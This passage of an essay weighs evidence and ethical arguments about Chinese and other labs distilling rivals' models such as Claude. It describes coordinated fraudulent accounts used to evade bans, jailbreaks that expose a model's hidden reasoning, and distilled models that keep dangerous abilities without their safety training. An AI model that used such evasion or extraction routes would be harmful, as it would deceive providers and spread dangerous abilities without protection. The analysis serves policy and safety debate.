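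ByteDance's refusal may also be only partial. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) notes that the original report didn't describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation. Neither Zhang's reported remarks nor Zhu's explanation rules out using outside models to write tasks or grade answers. If ByteDance does that, comparing it with Moonshot shows at most the effect of copying answers.

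Microsoft AI also avoided training on other companies' answers, and its MAI-Thinking-1 model came fairly close to strong commercial models, especially in mathematics. Two companies with such different results are too few to separate the effect of the policy from the effects of everything else about them.

### What would settle it

The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the copied data and once without. According to CNAS, outsiders can't do this because they don't have the Chinese lab's base model, its private training data or the copied text, and full training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models can't replace this test. Chinese models do relatively well on software and science benchmarks and worse on abstract puzzles, which could mean either that their developers copied the easier skills or that they concentrated on the useful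 ones.

Labs could run a much cheaper version of this experiment. If copied data enters mainly during fine-tuning, as Lambert and Millidge say, a lab could start from one pretrained model and repeat only the later stages, several times with the copied data and several times without it, to average out random variation. Some labs have probably done this already, since engineers use such comparisons to decide whether to keep a dataset, but an accused lab has little reason to publish the results.

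The outcome would also depend on what replaced the copied data. Suppose a model scores 60% on a coding test with no outside traces, 68% with traces from an open-weight model and 70% with traces from Claude. Claude's contribution is 10 points if the lab would otherwise have used no outside traces, but only 2 if it would have used the open-weight model's. Some of the disagreement between Anthropic and its critics may come from using different baselines. A full answer would also need to account for whether the open-weight model was itself trained on Claude's outputs.

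The other useful evidence would come from a lab that loses access to outside models. Something close to this may be happening at Zhipu, which planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It hadn't done so by 26 November. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said this was partly because American companies' safeguards against distillation had become more effective. If that is correct, it is the best public evidence so far that a Chinese lab's schedule depends on American models. But the explanation comes from a single anonymous source, and a delay of weeks would fit Xu's prediction of a temporary setback.

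Chip restrictions will make the rest of this episode hard to interpret. On 19 November a US rule came into force that limits Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. The same source thought the rule could push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Moonshot expects to need a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses that computing power entirely. Any slowdown in 2027 could come from the chip rule or from losing access to Claude and GPT. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to follow a lab that lost access to the models but kept its chips, for long enough to see whether it caught up again.

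## Whether distilling a rival's model is wrong

A lab can wrong a rival without gaining much from it, so we can judge the lab's conduct without better measurements of the gain. The accused labs allegedly lied about who they were, broke the terms of service and trained their models on a competitor's text. The lying is the easiest to condemn, and it is just as wrong when a lab wants the rival's model to grade its own model's work as when it wants answers to copy. It is much harder to show that copying a model's answers is wrong in itself.

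### Attack, theft or competition

Anthropic describes distillation in general as legitimate but calls the campaigns "distillation attacks". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls them theft. When a CNBC interviewer asked Jensen Huang of Nvidia on 28 September 2026 whether distillation was plunder, he replied, "That's called competition," according to IT之家's *英伟达CEO黄仁勋回应AI模型蒸馏争议* (2026). In November, Gizmodo's *The Nvidia Scandal Is Only Half the Story of China’s AI Workarounds* (Wright, 2026) called distillation a common practice that is "not technically illegal" in the United States, under a subheading that called it theft "depending on your point of view".

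Lambert argues in Interconnects that "distillation attack" is a "horrible term" because he expects people who know little about the technique, including some policymakers, to associate all distillation with crime. He would call what the Chinese labs did "jailbreaking or abuse", since he objects to how they got the outputs, not to training on them. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, takes a similar view. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she said distillation is "not inherently nefarious" and treated the campaigns as one kind of misuse of a commercial service, alongside scams and cyberattacks.

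"Theft" is a poor description of distilling a rival's model. Anthropic still has Claude after a rival distills it, and as Toner points out, nobody can steal a whole model this way. Someone who stole the file containing Claude's parameters would have all of Claude's capabilities, whereas a distiller gets material for one part of training a different model. Toner acknowledges, though, that using a competitor's model to recreate its training data might count as improperly acquiring a trade secret.

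The word "attack" fits a jailbreak that gets a model to reveal its hidden reasoning, but not a request that the provider answers for other customers every day. Anthropic says the pattern of requests distinguishes an attack from normal use, because one prompt may look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts don't. Looking for this pattern is a good way to detect distillation, but repetition doesn't make distillation wrong, since honest customers also send large batches of similar prompts.

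Lambert's terms also don't cover a lab that pays under its own name and trains on ordinary answers, because it hasn't jailbroken anything. If the lab had agreed not to train on those answers, it broke a contract.

### Broken agreements and false names

According to the argument from broken agreements, a lab that opens an account agrees not to use the service to build a competing model, and breaking an agreement is wrong without a good excuse. A lab that uses the service to build a competing model therefore acts wrongly unless it has such an excuse.

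A separate argument is that it is wrong to get something by lying about who you are if the other side would have refused had it known the truth. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, citing national security, so Chinese labs that used false accounts got something the company had decided not to sell them.

These two wrongs can occur separately. Suppose a lab opens one account under its own name, pays full price for 10 million answers and trains its chatbot on them. It has copied the provider's model without deceiving anyone. If the terms forbid training, it has broken the agreement. If they don't mention training, the provider can complain only that the lab took advantage of its investment. Another lab, which the provider has banned, might open 1,000 accounts under invented names and use them to translate its staff handbook. That lab has deceived the provider, but it hasn't used the answers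 to train a model.

Weak enforcement may partly excuse a lab that breaks the agreement. Lambert writes that providers have mostly not enforced the rule, and that most start-ups and small research groups have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. When a company knows that people break its rule and does nothing for years, the rule loses some of its moral force, because customers can reasonably conclude that the company doesn't mind. Whether a court would enforce the rule is a separate question. But a lab that uses false names can't use this excuse, because it would have no reason to hide if it believed the provider didn't mind.

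Both arguments apply to using a rival's model to help make training data as much as to copying its outputs. The leading providers' terms are broad enough to cover grading and writing questions, and a lab that signs up under a false name deceives the provider whatever it asks the model to do. DeepSeek allegedly used the same fraudulent accounts to have Claude grade answers and to collect its reasoning for training.

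### Benefiting from a rival's investment

Pukar Hamal, who founded the AI security firm SecurityPal, compares unauthorised distillation to a student who asks to copy the homework of someone who went to the lectures and did the work, according to eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained* (2026). Anthropic's complaint that rivals acquire its model's abilities for a fraction of the time and cost rests on the same idea. The argument is that:

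1. the provider spent a great deal to develop its model's abilities;
2. the distiller gets some of those abilities cheaply, without sharing the cost;
3. it is unfair to take the benefit of someone's work in this way, and if many companies do it, fewer will invest.

So distilling a rival's model is wrong.

Copying can discourage investment by reducing the time a company has to profit from a new skill before rivals match it. Suppose a skill costs $1 billion to develop and earns the company $100 million a month until a rival matches it. With a 12-month lead, the company makes a profit of $200 million. If copying shortens the lead to eight months, it loses $200 million.

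But any competition shortens a lead, and customers gain from the lower prices. No company is entitled to a 12-month lead. To show that copying does harm, a provider would need evidence that copying shortens leads much more than independent work would, and by enough to discourage investment. That evidence doesn't exist yet. Toner thinks several other factors help Chinese labs keep up at least as much as distillation does.

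A distiller who pays can also argue that it paid the asking price. Huang told CNBC that other companies have taken Nvidia's products apart almost completely to learn how they work. He said he would rather they didn't, but that competition makes everything better. The provider's best answer is that it set the price for ordinary use, just as a concert ticket would cost more if it included the right to sell recordings.

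Rivals that refuse to distil may have a better complaint than the provider whose model is distilled. ByteDance's policy against distilling rivals reportedly dates from 2023 (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If the policy is why ByteDance fell behind in language models, its competitors overtook it partly by breaking a rule that ByteDance followed.

An analogy suggests that the argument counts much less against a lab that uses a rival's model only for help. Suppose two students each pay a tutor £1,000. One memorises the tutor's model answers, and the other writes essays for the tutor to mark. Both later open tutoring businesses in the same town. The first can sell the tutor's own answers to the tutor's customers, while the second sells essays that the tutor's marking improved. The tutor has a reasonable complaint against the first student but hardly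 any against the second, since teachers expect their pupils to use what they learn.

However, memorising the answers didn't harm the tutor. If the first student had only recited them in an exam, the victims would have been the examiners and the other candidates. The tutor has a complaint only once the student sells the answers. Similarly, a hospital that trains a private model on a chatbot's summaries harms the provider much less than a lab that sells a rival chatbot.

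The second student could also do wrong. If the student used the tutor's marks on 100,000 of the student's own essays to build a machine that graded just as the tutor did, selling that machine would be copying the tutor's marking. An AI lab would be doing the same if it trained its own reward model on Claude's grades and sold it as a grading service.

The tutor's complaint is about fairness, so it applies mainly to copying. The investment argument applies to anything that shortens the provider's lead. That could include help with practice tasks and training software even if, as Lambert says in his natolambert post, grading alone helps little.

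### Dangerous abilities without safeguards

Anthropic's most serious argument concerns harm to people outside the industry. Its models have abilities that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and it limits these uses with safeguards. A distilled model may gain the abilities without the safeguards. On this argument, distilling such a model is wrong because it is wrong to spread dangerous abilities without protection. Anthropic adds that foreign labs could supply distilled models to armies and surveillance agencies, and that the danger grows if the labs publish the weights. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same argument, using coding as an example. It says a student model can keep its teacher's programming ability, which is useful for hacking, while learning little of the teacher's safety training.

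The evidence on whether safety behaviour survives copying is mixed, but a bigger problem for the safety argument against distillation is that the wrong lies in releasing a dangerous model without adequate protection, however it was made. Suppose one lab copies Claude, adds strong safeguards of its own and tests the result carefully, while another builds an equally capable model with no outside help and releases it unprotected. The safety objection applies to the second lab, even though it distilled nothing. Distillation is relevant because it is one way to get a dangerous model sooner.

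Even if a dangerous ability would have reached the public anyway, copying that brings it six months early leaves defenders six months less to prepare. Sokhansanj asks policymakers to work out how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict it. The relevant measure is how much sooner the ability arrives, so a distilled model adds little if a similar one would have existed a month later anyway.

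Some of Anthropic's opponents also dispute that restricting access makes people safer. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter that Huang published in July, says defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. But it also concedes that nobody can recall weights once released, and that modified versions are hard to trace. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), Huang goes further and calls on Anthropic to offer its restricted cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos, to everyone, a view that gives him little reason to worry about copies.

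The argument can apply to assistance as well as copying, depending on the subject. A lab that has Claude grade its model's attempts to break into test computers may do more to spread dangerous abilities than one that copies a million recipes from Claude. The Frontier Model Forum is particularly concerned about requests to explain a grade in full, because the explanation contains reasoning that a student model can learn from, while a bare score contains almost none.

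### The accusers' own training data

Clément Delangue, who co-founded and runs Hugging Face, accuses the leading labs of hypocrisy. All of them distilled "at the very least" the web and grew rich from it, Delangue (2026) wrote on X in May, and now they use lawyers and lobbyists to stop others from doing the same. He called this "pulling the ladder", much as a Chinese critic later accused Anthropic of kicking it away. Set out in full, the argument is that:

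1. the leading labs trained their models on other people's work, often without asking;
2. if that was acceptable, training on the text their models write is acceptable too;
3. if it wasn't, the labs have no right to complain when others do the same to them.

So the labs' complaint fails either way.

The second premise is true only if the two cases are alike, and they differ in at least one important way. Most people whose writing is on the web had no agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic, but a distiller with an account does. The labs can also argue that a distilled chatbot competes directly with the model it copies, while a chatbot is a very different product from a novel or a news report. Many writers would reply that chatbots compete with them too.

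The third premise is about who may complain. Hypocrisy weakens Anthropic's standing as an accuser, but it doesn't make the false accounts acceptable, and others can still condemn both Anthropic's conduct and its rival's. The copying also doesn't help the writers whose work Claude was trained on, since a lab that trains on Claude's text benefits indirectly from that work and doesn't ask or pay them either.

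The charge of inconsistency is more damaging to the US government, which is supposed to apply the same rules to everyone. Klaassen (2026) notes in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that on 1 September the Justice Department sided with OpenAI against the *New York Times* and other publishers. It told the court that training on copyrighted text was fair use and called OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative". About a week later, US security agencies condemned Chinese labs for training on American models' outputs. According to eWeek, Max Pritt, a lawyer for authors suing AI companies, told CNBC that the administration had worked to protect technology companies' intellectual property but had said little about creators' work.

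The government could consistently let anyone train on a journalist's article without permission and object only to the false accounts and ban evasion used to get Claude's answers. But it would be inconsistent if it also called training on those answers theft, regardless of who did it or how they got them.

The argument that AI labs took writers' text without asking is a better defense of copying a rival model's outputs than of using the model to help make training data, for example by grading answers. The labs hire and pay the people who grade answers for them. A lab that used false accounts to get grading from Claude therefore can't say that Anthropic did the same to human graders.

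In an earlier post, Delangue argued that fair use should cover distillation, especially when the result is an open model that anyone can use. He meant using other models to test one's own, to evaluate inputs or "to add a little bit to your datasets". Most of these uses are assistance, and the copying is on a small scale. His argument is a reasonable defence of what many small developers do, but it doesn't extend to the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

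### A seller that forbids competition

Suppose a consultancy teaches a furniture company to run its warehouses, under a contract that bars the client from ever competing with the consultancy. Five years later the consultancy starts a delivery business and tells the client to stop delivering furniture for other shops. Even though the client signed the contract, most people would think it unreasonable because it protects the consultancy from competition of any kind. They would probably accept a clause that protected only what the consultancy had made, such as a ban on photocopying its manual and selling the copies.

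Distillers can use this case to argue that people may normally use what they buy as they like, even to compete with the seller, and that a seller who wants to forbid this needs a better reason than avoiding competition. On this argument, AI companies often have no better reason for their non-compete clauses, so breaking one isn't a serious wrong.

This defence is stronger for assistance than for copying. A clause that only stopped customers from training on a model's answers would be like the ban on selling the manual. The clauses OpenAI and Anthropic use are closer to the consultant's broad clause, because they cover much more than copied answers and forbid more products as the companies expand.

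But an unreasonable clause is a much better reason to negotiate, buy elsewhere or refuse openly than to sign the contract and secretly break it. Breaking it would be easier to excuse if every consultant who understood warehouses insisted on the same clause. The providers of the leading closed models come close to this, but labs can also use good open-weight models with permissive licences.

Huang defends distillation as competition, and he advises companies that dislike it to know their customers and turn off the service. This advice accepts that a seller may refuse to deal with a rival, and it works only if customers say who they are. He also told Axios in July that companies should face consequences for violating contracts or privacy. His position therefore does not support a lab that signs up under thousands of false names.

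### Learning from other people's work

People learn by studying what others have made, and society benefits because each generation can build on the last one's work. If training on a model's output is learning of this kind, it should be acceptable too. Huang told Axios that learning from AI and other sources of knowledge is "fundamental to intelligence". The open letter calls distillation part of a "long tradition" of learning from and improving on existing technology, and says this tradition has driven innovation since the open-source software movement began.

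The analogy to human learning works best for public text, such as the ChatGPT conversations that users post online. A closed model's answers usually go to one customer under a contract. A student model can also learn from a million answers in days and then serve millions of people, whereas someone who learns physics from a textbook needs years to become a rival to its author and can then teach only a few hundred students at a time. Customs that work for human learners don't establish what rules should apply to models, or that distillation is wrong.

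The argument covers both training on a rival model's outputs and using that model to grade another model's work, because a person learns from having their work marked just as surely as from reading. The letter's definition of distillation is equally broad, since it includes using one model's outputs to help "improve" another.

However, the letter also says that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns, and it asks for targeted legal and commercial remedies. This may be why companies on both sides of the dispute could sign it. The programmer Simon Willison found only its support for distillation surprising. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, still signed within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic had not signed by early August.

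All of these companies have money at stake, and Anthropic's interest is the opposite of Nvidia's and Hugging Face's. Huang himself says free AI should be great for chips, which Nvidia sells. In September he and Delangue appeared together on CNBC to discuss Nvidia's $12.9 billion deal to buy Hugging Face (*Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue*, 2026). Delangue had made his argument four months earlier, but the two men's views no longer count as independent.

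### The harm of condemning too much

Lambert defends distillation mainly on the grounds that attacking it would hurt the researchers and small companies that depend on it. If officials treat the technique as shameful or criminal, he argues, they will make rules that scare these users off, while Chinese labs will probably carry on. He concludes that critics should condemn the specific misconduct rather than the technique.

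He doesn't expect Congress to ban open models outright. He fears vague rules that would expose anyone who builds on a Chinese open-weight model to legal risk, or paperwork that only a large company could manage. He estimates that American developers would need at least six months to build widely used replacements, and that many researchers would by then have moved to closed services or other subjects. He notes that NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models.

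Toner told the senators that academics commonly distil commercial models, and that people largely see this as legitimate unless the result competes commercially with the original. She warned that measures aimed only at distillation could restrict how American companies sell their products, or use up resources the companies need to detect cyberattacks.

This argument is good advice about wording and policy, but it doesn't excuse any particular distillation campaign. Lambert accepts that nobody should extract information that a model's developer meant to keep hidden. He also has a personal stake, because the Olmo models he worked on were trained partly on the outputs of closed models. Toner draws the line at commercial competition, but that line is hard to apply to a free chatbot that people use instead of a paid one.

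A broad condemnation would do even more harm to the practice of using models to help make training data. Many university teams can't afford to replace a model's grades with human ones, so a rule that treated those grades as stolen would make much of their research unaffordable.

### Clean provenance

Microsoft has made avoiding distillation a selling point. When it launched MAI-Thinking-1, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said the company had trained the model "with absolutely zero distillation". He also promised business customers a "clean, and commercially licensed data lineage", according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Targets Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model*. The pitch was that buyers who know where a model's data came from face fewer legal surprises.

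One moral argument is that a developer wrongs its own customers by hiding its use of a rival's model, even if it did nothing wrong to the rival. Customers bear some of the risk if a model's training leads to lawsuits or leaves it with another model's faults, and a seller who knows about a serious risk to its customers should tell them. This is one of the more convincing arguments in the dispute because it holds regardless of one's view of Anthropic's terms or its training data.

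Disclosure matters for assistance as well, since a model used as a judge can pass on its preferences without supplying any text. A customer who reads "zero distillation" wouldn't learn that Alibaba's Qwen models helped choose which web pages MAI-Thinking-1 learned from. Microsoft AI did disclose this in its technical report, which is more useful than the slogan. "Clean" is also a generous word for the data. Even without rivals' outputs, it includes a crawl of tens of billions of web pages, whose writers may not have been asked for permission. It is hard to see how Microsoft could have licensed all those pages, and Gizmodo was still waiting for an explanation.

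Customers may not care much. Hamal, who compared distillation to copying homework, also said he would run Kimi K3 at his company if it saved money and someone had checked it for hidden backdoors.

### With permission, payment and a real name

Suppose Anthropic agrees in writing to let a rival train a model on 10 million of Claude's answers. The rival gives its real name, explains what it is doing and pays the price Anthropic set for this use. The rival hasn't lied or broken a promise. Anthropic can't complain about its lost investment, since it could have asked for more money or refused. The remaining objections come from people who weren't part of the deal.

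The writers whose work trained Claude are one such group. If they had a fair claim against Anthropic before the licence, they still have it, and Anthropic now earns money from their work a second time. Their objection is weaker if the rival buys only grades, which contain very little of anyone's writing.

The rival's customers may also object, since the rival's honesty with Anthropic doesn't help them unless the rival tells them too. And if ten developers buy answers from the same teacher model, people who compare three chatbots before making a decision may get the same mistake three times. The open letter warns against relying on a handful of closed models, and widespread licensing could recreate that reliance across products with different brand names. Sharing a judge model could have the same effect to a lesser degree.

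The most serious remaining objection is about safety. Anthropic can waive its own rights, but it can't consent on behalf of the people a cyberattack would hurt. If the rival's model gains dangerous abilities from Claude's answers or grades and the rival releases it without safeguards, both companies share the blame.
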